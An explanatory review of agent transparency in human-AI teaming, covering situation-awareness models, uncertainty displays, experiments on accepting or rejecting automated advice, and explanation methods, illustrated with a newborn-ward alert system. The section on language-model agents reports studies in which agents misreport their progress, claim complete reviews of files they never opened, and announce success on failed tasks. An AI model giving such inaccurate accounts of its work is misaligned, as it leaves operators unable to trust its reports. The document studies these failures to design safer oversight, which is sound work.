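The National Academies use the term "AI self-awareness" for a system's model of itself, which tracks its performance and abilities so that the system can call for help or attach an accurate confidence level to its output. They add that the term does not imply consciousness.

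The operator model has the least support. In 2022 the National Academies still listed as an open question whether a system performs better when it is aware of the operator's state. Holder, Huang and colleagues add in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that AI agents are worse than people at noticing when someone needs information they haven't asked for. A cautious design would record what the nurse has done, such as opening an alert, without trying to infer what the nurse is thinking.

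Endsley says that people who work with an AI system need to be aware of the taskwork, the agent and the teamwork, according to *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, SKYbrary's summary of a talk she gave. For the nurse, these are the babies' condition, the state of the alert system, and who is dealing with what. A supplier's detailed view of the algorithm covers only the agent.

### Actions, reasons and outcomes

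Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's three levels to describe what an operator should be able to see of an AI agent. They worked mainly on military robots and unmanned vehicles. Their model, known as SAT, has these levels:

1. What the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
2. Why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
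3. What it expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

Suppose software recommends which of several unmanned vehicles to send to a target. At level 1, a dashed line on the map could show the proposed route and become solid once the operator confirms it. At level 2, the size of each vehicle's icon could show how soon it would arrive, and a faded icon could mean it lacks the right equipment. The operator would see why the software did not recommend the nearest vehicle. At level 3, a row of blocks could show how much fuel the plan would use, with blocks turning red if the plan would cut into the reserve.

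Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Showing only these saves reading time, but an operator who can't see the reasons is less likely to notice that the recommendation is based on a mistake.

SAT is meant to help operators accept good advice and reject bad advice. Chen and colleagues don't expect trust to rise whenever a display shows more, because trust should fall if the display shows that the software is unreliable. A supplier who reports only that operators trusted the new display more has therefore not shown that it works.

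SAT's first level does not clearly require the system to show the data it is working from. Mor Vered and colleagues include this data in a rival list, published in the OZCHI workshop collection *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), which defines level 1 as the basic facts about the input as the agent perceives them. On the ward, these would include the temperature the software is using and the time of the reading. If the reading is six hours old, the nurse can dismiss the estimate without studying the reasoning. A good display would combine these facts with SAT's account of goals and actions.

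A design team can work out the content of each level by analysing the software the same way it analyses the operator's job. In a project described by Holder and colleagues, the designers of an AI assistant for cyber security analysts listed the data the AI would take in, the assessments it would make and the predictions or recommendations it would produce, along with the uncertainty in each. They then worked out how a person would need to use those details. If a planned algorithm gives no access to its assumptions, the analysis can also reveal this while the team still has time to choose another.

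### Letting the operator answer back

The first version of SAT covered only information passing from the agent to the operator. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) proposed a two-way version in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. The operator can correct the agent's goals, reasoning or predictions, and the agent also shows its estimate of what the operator and the rest of the team are doing.

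In one example, a planning agent displays the three constraints it has considered. The operator has an intelligence report that makes one of them irrelevant, and tells the agent to ignore that constraint. Without the display, the operator might never have learned that it was making the plan worse. In another example, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad displays its estimate of what the soldiers are doing. A soldier who sees a mistake there knows that the robot's next move may also be wrong.

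A nurse might mark ten minutes of erratic heart signals as caused by lifting the baby, and the software would then recalculate the infection risk without them. But the nurse could be wrong, and if the estimate dropped without any sign of the correction, staff could miss a real infection. The system should therefore show the estimate with and without the disputed readings, and keep the correction visible to whoever takes over the baby's care.

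This part of the model is mostly a proposal. Holder and colleagues point out that far fewer studies have examined information passing from people to AI systems than from AI systems to people.

### Showing and explaining

Display transparency means showing what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts, while it is working. An explanation gives the reason for an output, usually afterwards. The National Academies expect that when time is short, the display will support the operator's current decision, while explanations will mostly improve the mental model the operator brings to the next case. An explanation can help with both if the operator has time to study it before deciding.

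*Explainable and Transparent AI* (Endsley, 2019) illustrates transparency with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The crews needed to see immediately that MCAS was acting and that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, because even a complete explanation of the software's logic could not have helped them after the flight.

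Display transparency and explanation overlap in practice, because both can contain reasons. "Alert raised because of pauses in breathing" is display transparency if it appears with the alert, and an explanation if the nurse asks for it an hour later. The requirement depends on when the operator needs the reason and how long they have to read it.

At a 2019 panel organised by the National Academies, Robert Hoffman argued that "transparency" is a misused metaphor, because transparent things are hard to see and people can't understand what they can't see. He preferred "apparency". His point is useful to designers because a supplier can publish all of a system's code and the nurse using it may still not know what it is doing.

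### Where the published lists agree

The National Academies compared seven published lists of what a system should make visible. Most cover the system's current state, including its mode if it has more than one. Most also cover its goals, plans and progress. The lists commonly include the reasons for the system's behaviour and its ability to handle the present situation, and several include what it will do next.

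The lists differ more on other items. Endsley and Wickens want the system to show which data it is using. Lyons adds environmental conditions that could affect performance. Some lists include the system's past record, and others cover the division of work between people and machines.

The lists are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues based theirs partly on Endsley's model and partly on work by John Lee, who co-wrote another of the seven, and Endsley chaired the committee that compared them. The committee acknowledged that researchers don't yet know which items are most valuable in real time, so an item on only two lists may still be essential. On the ward, the age of the readings probably matters more than the system's goal, because the goal never changes.

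Builders also disagree about what transparency is for. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of early builders of systems made of several language-model agents, some wanted transparency to teach users what a system can't do. Others saw it mainly as a tool for developers to check what an agent is working on and what information it has. Users and developers probably need different screens. A nurse needs to see the system's limits that apply to this baby, while a developer investigating a bad alert needs the full record.

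### Four places where uncertainty enters

The National Academies cite a model by Endsley and Debra Jones that distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, which concern the data, their interpretation, the projection and the decision. The display items below are invented.

| Where the doubt lies | How it arises | What the display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Readings are missing, old, noisy or contradictory, or the sensor is unreliable | "Last temperature taken 6 hours ago" |
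| Interpretation | The software may combine or classify the data wrongly | "Signs fit infection and overheating about equally well" |
| Projection | Nobody can be sure how the situation will develop | A forecast line for temperature, inside a shaded band that widens with time |
| Decision | The chosen action may not have the result the operator wants | For "call now" and "recheck in 30 minutes", how often each would have delayed treatment in similar past cases |

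The system must show why it is uncertain, because a nurse can't choose the next step from a risk estimate alone. Suppose it gives two babies the same 60% risk of infection. For one baby, the uncertainty comes from an old temperature reading, so the nurse can resolve it in a minute by taking a new one. The other baby's readings are all recent but fit two illnesses, so the nurse needs a doctor and perhaps a blood test.

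Uncertainty about the decision is the easiest kind to forget because it depends on the action as well as the diagnosis. The software may diagnose an infection in a baby with near certainty but have little basis for predicting whether a particular treatment will work.

How a system displays probabilities also matters. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds increase from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. They suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare probabilities. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people who face a loss tend to take more risks. A system that always did this would steer the operator, so showing both seems safer.

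### What language-model agents can report about themselves

Many new decision-support systems use a language-model agent, which works through a task in steps by searching records, running programs and writing messages. Such an agent can fill the display with a fluent sentence for every item on the lists, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many of these sentences would be wrong.

Progress is a good test because the correct answer is easy to establish. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents handle simulated telephone-company customers and end each message with a tag naming the stage of the work. They checked each tag against the actual state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before they changed anything and nearly 90% of the time once the task was finished. In between, they were right only 6% to 12% of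 the time, and usually named a stage they had already passed.

The newer GPT-6 Astra had a different weakness. After Wang and colleagues removed extra formatting that their scoring program rejected, the model's tags were right at every check in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, when it tended to mark finished tasks as unfinished. This error is better for an operator, since rechecking finished work does less harm than trusting unfinished work. But a display designed around the older models' weakness would not have been designed to guard against it.

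An agent's reports of which inputs it used are also unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and to describe how they had scoped the review. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had not touched every file. It admitted this in 152 of those runs, but in the other 622 (about 80%) it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

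An operator also can't rely on a system's claim that it has finished the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents designed to explicitly announce completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Having another language model read the record and judge the result may not solve this, because these judges tended to treat long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success.

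In all three studies, the researchers could catch the false reports because ordinary software had recorded what the agents did or the state they left behind. Such records are a better source than the agents' own reports, and a decision-support system can keep them and show them to the operator. If an agent summarises a baby's notes for a doctor, the screen should show "31 of 40 documents opened", taken from the log, and list the other nine. This count may still overstate what the agent read, because opening a document doesn't mean reading all of it.

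The approach is older than language-model agents. In another paper in the OZCHI collection, Steven Wark and colleagues describe a system that lets one person supervise more than a dozen unmanned vehicles. It records which reports and processing steps contributed to each output. When an intelligence report changes, the software can trace which vehicles' tasks need review and show the operator why. The main drawback is that someone has to decide what to record and usually has to write checks for whether a task is finished separately for each kind of task.

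### The edge of its own competence

Logs are less useful for judging whether the system can handle the current case, which may be what an operator most wants to know. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of the models were overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model estimated a 77% chance of success after finishing its tasks, when the true rate was 22%. Newer models may do better, but a designer should assume overconfidence until tests on the actual system show otherwise.

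However, Barkan and colleagues found that most models did better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they went on to complete than to tasks they failed. A model's confidence can therefore help rank cases even when the number itself is wrong, and the system's record can be used to correct the number. If software attached 90% confidence to 200 past alerts and 120 of those babies turned out to be infected, the display should show 60% the next time the software produces 90%.

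Asking the model to look for faults in the finished work also helps. In the overconfidence study, this tended to produce the most accurate estimates, though it reduced the overconfidence without eliminating it.

A related problem is whether an agent can tell when it needs to look something up. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) introduces a test in which an agent must judge whether it needs outside help before it may start the task. The test scores that judgement separately from what the agent does. A ward could use the same method to check whether an agent recognises that it needs the current dosing chart before it recommends a dose.

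The table sets out what these results imply for a display. The alternatives in the last column are suggestions.

| Item | Can the agent's own report be trusted? | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | It can restate its instructions, but the display doesn't need it to | The stored instruction |
| Inputs used | No | Log of the records it opened |
| Progress | Depends on the model and the stage of the task | Checks on the state of the records |
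| Next action | Only as a statement of intent | A stored plan, with approval required for any departure from it |
| Confidence | Useful for ranking cases, but usually too high | Past results for similar cases |
| Limits | No | Test results, and automatic checks for unusual cases |

Past results are lacking for the unusual cases in which the operator most needs them. If the system has never assessed a baby of 600 grams, it has no record to use in correcting its confidence. Ordinary software can at least compare each baby's weight, age and available readings with those in the test data, and replace the percentage with "no results for babies this small". This catches only the kinds of unusual case that somebody thought to check for. A baby with a rare heart defect might pass every check, and the nurse would have to notice the problem without a warning from the system.

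## What experiments show about displaying reasoning and confidence

To test whether seeing a system's reasoning helps operators accept good advice and reject bad advice, researchers usually give people advice that is sometimes wrong, vary what the display shows, and count how often people accept the right and wrong advice. In most of these experiments, people who saw more of the reasoning accepted more of the right advice but were no better at rejecting the wrong advice.

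### Counting two kinds of mistake

Misuse is accepting wrong advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that operators accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject.

Suppose software on a newborn ward advises nurses that certain babies can safely wait to see a doctor. It gives this advice 200 times and is right 150 times, or 75%. No ward should use software this unreliable, but the figure matches one of the main experiments. The table compares three invented displays. Display A shows only the advice, while B and C also show reasons.

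| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hits) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 144 of 150 (96%) |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 75% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | about 1.10 | about 1.53 | about 1.75 |
| Bias, *c* | about −0.29 | about −0.51 | about −0.88 |

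Nurses using display A are right 75% of the time overall, which is no better than if they had accepted all the advice without reading it.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) from how readily they accept any advice (bias). Let *H* be the hit rate and *F* the share of wrong advice that people accept. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

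*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

For display B, *H* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.4, so *d′* is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. A *d′* of zero means people cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting advice.

Leaning towards accepting advice is sensible when the advice is usually right and both mistakes do equal harm. In this example it stops being sensible once misuse does more than three times as much harm as disuse, because right advice is only three times as common as wrong advice. Here misuse delays a sick baby's treatment, while disuse sends a doctor on an unnecessary visit. If a delay is ten times as bad as a visit, the total harm is 230 units with display A, 215 with B and 256 with C, so C does the most harm despite having the best accuracy and sensitivity.

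For an infection alert, the worse error is instead to reject correct advice. Doing so may leave an infection untreated, while accepting a wrong alert may only lead to an unnecessary blood test. A display that raises the hit rate is then useful even if the rate of correct rejections stays the same. A test report should therefore give both rates separately for advice to act and advice to wait.

### The vehicle experiments

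*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an influential early experiment in which participants directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that offered a first-choice plan and an alternative. On three of the eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent made the first choice wrong. Performance and trust rose as the display showed more information, but workload and response time did not.

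*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants correctly accepted the agent's plan 87% of the time when they could see its reasons, 11% more than when they saw only the plan. When they could also see what the agent was uncertain about, the rate was 89%, which was not a reliable difference. These rates suggest that most of the benefit came from showing the reasoning.

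Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) studied both kinds of mistake in a larger experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission to choose between two vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, on how much each of these mattered for that mission, and on route conditions such as rain. Software called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

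On half the missions, students saw only how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. On the other half, they also saw bar charts of the scores it had calculated, with a symbol for every condition it had taken into account. When the Recommender was wrong, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. Students could find these errors by comparing the charts with the map, because a symbol would be missing or the number beside it would be wrong.

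These are the results for the 64 students who saw no confidence labels:

| | Weights only | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Students who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct advice and decided faster. They also rated their workload slightly lower and trusted the Recommender slightly more. But they were no better at catching its mistakes, even though the mistakes were on the screen. Each student received wrong advice 50 times, so a shortage of data doesn't explain this.

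Overall accuracy, calculated from the hit and correct rejection rates, rose from about 82% to 86.5%. During practice, the same students had chosen correctly 84% of the time without advice. Advice without the full reasoning may therefore not have helped these students, although the practice missions may have been easier.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this task, two of them new. On average, showing more reasoning raised hits, sensitivity, speed and trust, and lowered workload. It also made people agree with the advice more often and did not improve correct rejections.

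The pooled result is probably a little too favourable. Neither new experiment found a significant gain in sensitivity on its own, and all six experiments come from one research group. The pool also omits at least one unfavourable result. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues found that greater transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity in a similar task. That study cannot be in the pool, because all four of the older experiments there found a gain in sensitivity. There may be a good reason for the omission, such as a difference in the task.

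### Why people still accept wrong advice

People may check advice less when they can see the reasons for it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could check the advice with a calculator by accepting a small penalty. Those who saw more of the reasoning checked less often and did not make more correct decisions. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is fair if checking is burdensome and accuracy doesn't fall. It would be worrying on a newborn ward, because a nurse who stops checking won't find out that the incubator is too warm.

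Another possibility is that a recommendation discourages people from examining the information that comes with it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students, who did the vehicle task both with and without recommendations. Some of them also saw the system's calculations, and after each mission they had to say whether those calculations were accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one, a statistically significant but very small difference.

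The 93% is more interesting than the difference because it suggests that students can find most errors in the calculations when the task requires them to look. They also had a minute for each mission, much longer than in the 2024 experiment, which may have helped. A design team could try having the nurse confirm one important input, such as the incubator setting, before accepting advice that a baby can wait. The vehicle experiments do not show that this would work, and on a busy ward a nurse might soon confirm the setting without looking.

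Students who saw the calculations chose the right vehicle significantly more often only when they also got a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the calculations to help more without one. But the benefit did not differ significantly between the two situations, so it remains unclear whether showing reasoning helps more alongside a recommendation.

Students took 14.2 seconds to reach a correct decision when they saw no calculations, 19.9 seconds when they saw only the final scores, and 15.7 seconds when they could also see how the system had reached each score. The extra detail seems to have made the scores quicker to use, so chart designers can't assume that a shorter display is faster to use.

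The effect of displaying reasoning also depends on how reliable people expect the system to be. In an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarise, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Seeing the reasoning improved correct rejections when they expected the advice to be less reliable, but not when they expected it to be highly reliable. If this holds elsewhere, displayed reasoning protects people least from wrong advice when they have good reason to expect the system to be reliable.

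Letting people ask for the reasoning has not solved the problem. In two new experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose the fuller display on a block of missions. Students chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and 33 of the 161 students never chose it. In the first experiment, students also rated each mission's difficulty, and they chose the fuller display more often for missions they thought were hard. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. People tend to look at the reasoning when a problem seems hard, but the advice can also be wrong on problems that seem easy.

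Telling people in advance what the advice takes into account also had promising results. In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students steered a simulated ship with advice from software called Caskade. The students knew a navigation rule that generally favoured turning right. In an earlier study, people had accepted correct advice to turn left only 48% of the time. Pharmer and colleagues built the rule into the software and told the students so, and the students accepted such advice 61% of the time. They accepted wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study.

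Studies in this area rarely find an improvement in both rates. This one comes from comparing two separate experiments, though, and the software changed between them. Each student also encountered only four errors. Still, telling operators which factors a system uses requires very little effort.

### Labels that show confidence

In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the other 67 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right that often. Each label appeared on half the missions.

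On average, the labels did not improve accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The students did use them, however:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 74% | 64% |
| Bias, *c* | −0.23 | −0.53 |

The labels changed how readily students accepted advice but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Gains on one kind of mission roughly cancelled losses on the other. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft hoped a "somewhat confident" label would prompt students to study the reasoning more closely, so that the labels and the reasoning would work better together, but they found no sign of this.

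An older study with pilots had a better result. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the software's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence, updated throughout the flight. The pilots who saw its confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is the kind of replanning macrocognition researchers want a system to support.

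The most likely reason for the difference is how well the labels predicted whether the advice was right. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the icing software was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. A pilot could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some pilots reported doing so, although this meant rejecting some correct advice. In the vehicle experiment, even "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so a student who rejected it because of the label alone would usually have been wrong.

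A label can therefore settle a decision only if it moves the chance of being right past the point where the operator should act differently. If misuse costs *R* times as much as disuse, an operator with no other evidence should accept advice only when its chance of being right is above

*R* / (*R* + 1).

When the two mistakes are equally harmful, that point is 50%. For the advice that a baby can wait, where *R* was 10, it is about 91%. Labels of 60% and 90% would both mean "call a doctor", so the 90% label would wrongly reassure the nurse. Designers should work out this point for each decision before they choose the labels. When every label falls on the same side of the point, a low label can only serve as a prompt to check, and the operator needs the time and the means to do so.

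In a second experiment, with 56 students, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of them Caskade's confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation. The percentages had no significant effect on how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the software. When Caskade was wrong, students followed it 61% of the time if they saw its confidence and 51% if they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

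But the percentages gave a poor idea of how much the reliability varied:

| Confidence shown | How often the advice was right |
|---|---|
| 65–69% | 59% |
| 70–74% | 73% |
| 75–80% | 100% |

The confidence figures were so close together that students could not have guessed from them that some of the advice was little better than chance and some was never wrong. The results may therefore reflect a badly chosen scale more than the effect of confidence displays in general. Figures corrected using the software's past record would have shown the difference.

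Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also mention experiments in which people judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots. Showing them the software's certainty did not help, whether it appeared as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage. In other experiments they mention, where people also had another task to do, alarms with several grades of urgency worked better than on-off alarms. Busy people may rely more on a label because they have less time to check. Nurses are usually busy, so a ward should test its labels while nurses have other work to do.

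Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. In Sarter and Schroeder (2001), *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots handled simulated icing with no aid, a display of the aircraft's icing status, or a display of commands. Accurate information from either display helped. Inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those without an aid, especially with the command display.

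### Experiments with experts

Most of the vehicle experiments used students with about an hour of training. Experts know more about the work and may be better at noticing when a system's reasoning is wrong. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 ship navigators interpreted information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions and shallow water. They worked through 16 traffic situations with four levels of transparency.

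Navigators with more transparent displays had better situation awareness and no more mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to understand, but with enough transparency the navigators understood the system's reasoning as well as they did in simpler traffic. But they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning. Students in the vehicle task had decided faster when shown more reasoning, so a designer can't rely on their results for time-critical work.

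Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft list Skraaning and Jamieson's 2021 study of transparency in nuclear power plant control among the expert studies that generally support a benefit to performance. They also use it to warn that, while making one automatic component easier to understand is fairly simple, doing so throughout a control room can change who does what and how the team works together, with unexpected effects on performance. A supplier's test of a single recommendation window is therefore weak evidence of how a redesigned control room will work.

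The expert studies also do not answer the main question from the student experiments. The navigators were asked to interpret what the system was doing, not to accept or reject its advice, so the experiment did not measure how often they would correctly reject it. It is still unknown whether experienced navigators who see the system's reasoning will stop it from making a bad turn.

### Does the operator know more?

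Researchers who measure awareness directly have to decide which questions are fair. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) used 45 college students to test displays meant for soldiers who work with a small robotic vehicle. One group saw the robot's current condition. A second group also saw zones that could help or harm it, and a third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty.

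The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the four questions that the main analysis compared across all of them. An overall statistical test showed some difference among the groups, but comparisons between particular groups showed none. The group with the most information had the lowest average, so the experiment is not good evidence that the fuller displays improved awareness of what everyone could see.

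The result looks very different for a question about why the robot's resources had fallen, but the first group's display did not show the zones that caused the losses. That group scored 31%, and the other two scored 86% and 79%. Boyce and colleagues rightly left this question out of the main comparison, because people obviously know more about something they can see.

The same problem may affect other studies that report better awareness. If navigators who can see a system's reasoning understand that reasoning better, this shows that the display is readable, but not that they know more about the other ships. A test on the newborn ward should therefore include some questions about the babies that nurses could answer with either display, such as which baby is getting worse.

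Extra information can also hinder people. One early study that Bhaskara reviewed found that an agent's reasons and predictions improved awareness, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. In another, where an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route, adding the time of the report behind a recommendation did not make people more accurate and seemed to create ambiguity. Designers should therefore be cautious about showing the age of a reading on the ward, which is valuable mainly because the nurse can take a new one. They should be able to say what the operator will do with each item on the display.

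### What the reviews support

Reviews of these experiments generally find that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis by van de Merwe, includes a review of 17 papers. Their results mostly suggest that transparency improves awareness and performance, though they vary considerably between tasks.

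The largest statistical summary that Pharmer and colleagues cite, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, also found better accuracy, speed and awareness. However, Pharmer and colleagues describe its effect on accuracy as large in one place and small to medium in another, so their account is not a reliable guide to the size of the benefit. The meta-analysis also found that people depended more on automation when it was transparent, which helps if the automation performs better than they do but is harmful when it is wrong.

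Accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it can rise while people accept more wrong advice, as display C shows. The table below lists the outcomes separately.

| Outcome | What happens when the display shows more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Accepting right advice | Usually improves |
| Rejecting wrong advice | Usually no change; better in one experiment when people expected errors, and worse in another |
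| Awareness | Often improves, but partly because tests ask about what the display shows |
| Time | Usually the same or faster for students; slower for ship navigators |
| Workload | Usually no higher |
| Trust | Often rises |

The evidence is good enough to justify showing reasons when the main problem is that operators ignore good advice, but not to justify relying on them to catch bad advice. If misuse is the greater danger, the requirements need another safeguard, and a test has to show that it works.

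Such a test needs about 350 decisions about wrong advice with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct rejections from 60% to 70%, assuming the decisions are independent. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the team needs about 7,000 decisions per display to get that many. The team can shorten the test by adding errors, but operators who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The correct rejection rate in the shortened test is therefore probably higher than the rate the hospital will get.

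## Explaining outputs so that the operator can predict the system

The displays in the vehicle experiments showed how the software had scored the available options, but not what it would have recommended if the facts had been different. An operator who can predict how the recommendation would change is more likely to notice a mistake. For example, a nurse who knows that an overheated incubator raises a baby's estimated infection risk can expect a false alert when the incubator overheats.

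### What, why and what if

Sanneman and Shah built their SAFE-AI framework, set out in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, around what people need to know about an AI system's behaviour. Its three levels of explanation follow Endsley's levels of awareness:

1. What the system did or is doing, including the inputs it used.
2. Why it did that, and how the action serves its goals.
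3. What it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change to get a different result.

Level 1 can be difficult because a complex system can have thousands of inputs and outputs, and someone has to pick out the few that matter. One technique, by Kim and colleagues, sorts cases into groups, finds a typical example of each group and shows only some of its features.

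Level 2 explanations concern one case. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, which the AI researcher Tim Miller calls a foil. For example, a nurse may want to know why the system sent an alert for this baby and not for the baby in the next cot, and "fast heart rate" doesn't answer that question if both babies have one.

A well-known level 2 technique is LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. If *f* is the model and *x* the case, LIME chooses the simple formula *g* that minimises

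*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*),

where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the model near *x*, *π*ₓ sets how much each copy counts, and *Ω* penalises complicated formulas. The operator then sees which features mattered most in this case. The formula may be wrong about a case that differs much from this one.

For level 3, Hayes and Shah developed a technique for answering questions about a robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. A person can ask what the robot will do in a given state, or in which states it will take a given action.

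### Why reasons may not be enough

Sanneman and Shah illustrate the levels with a rover that searches for water on another planet. Its software identifies rocks from camera images, because water is more likely near certain types. The software weighs the value of examining each rock against the time required, and has to keep the rover from running out of power or entering terrain it can't cross. An engineer monitors the rover's health and a scientist monitors the research.

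They suggest pausing a simulated mission while the rover drives between two sites and asking the engineer three questions:

- **Level 1:** What is the current battery level?
- **Level 2:** How much power does the rover need to reach the next location?
- **Level 3:** Does it have enough to get there and perform the science task?

Suppose the battery holds 60 units and the drive takes 35. The engineer can work out that 25 will be left on arrival, but this doesn't answer the third question. If the science task takes 20 units and the rover must keep 10 in reserve, it will be 5 units short. Sanneman and Shah accept that a skilled engineer who knows the calculations could get from level 2 to level 3 unaided, but they want the system to give the level 3 answer when the calculation is too complex to do by hand in the time available.

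The questions are a rather weak test of whether the engineer can predict the software. The second is about the power needed for the trip, not why the software chose it. An engineer could answer all three correctly without knowing whether a rover short of power would skip the task or attempt it anyway, so a test should include that question too.

In other systems, even a correct list of reasons can produce a wrong prediction. In this invented example, the infection-alert system sends an alert when its estimate reaches 40%, and it calculates one baby's estimate as follows:

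| Part of the estimate | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 10 |
| Pauses in breathing | 15 |
| High temperature | 5 |
| Fast heart rate | 5 |
| High temperature and fast heart rate together | 30 |
| **Total** | **65** |

A simple list of reasons has no separate entry for the combination. If the display splits those 30 points equally between the two signs, the nurse sees 20 points for temperature, 20 for heart rate and 15 for pauses. A nurse who suspects a faulty thermometer would subtract 20 and conclude that the estimate would fall to 45% and the alert would remain. But a normal temperature would also remove the combination's 30 points, so the estimate would be 30% and there would be no alert.

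### Predicting forwards and reasoning backwards

The nurse could have avoided this mistake with what Sanneman and Shah call forward simulation, in which a person changes an input or a rule and sees what the system would do. In the notation above, the person chooses an altered input *x*′, and the system computes *f*(*x*′). The nurse would replace the doubtful temperature with a normal one and read off 30%.

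In backward reasoning, a person starts from an outcome they want, *y*, and looks for an input *x*′ that gives *f*(*x*′) = *y*. For example, the rover's engineer might ask how much charge the rover would need to complete the science task, and the answer is 65 units.

Backward reasoning is harder to build well because it can produce many answers, some of them useless. The alert would also disappear if the baby's heart rate were normal. In a system that considers age, it might disappear if the baby were two weeks older, which does not help the nurse. The designer therefore has to limit the search to inputs that could be wrong or that someone could change.

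The display also has to distinguish the estimate from the patient's actual condition. Typing in a normal temperature would clear the alert without making the baby better, so the system should allow this only as a marked trial that leaves the real alert in place.

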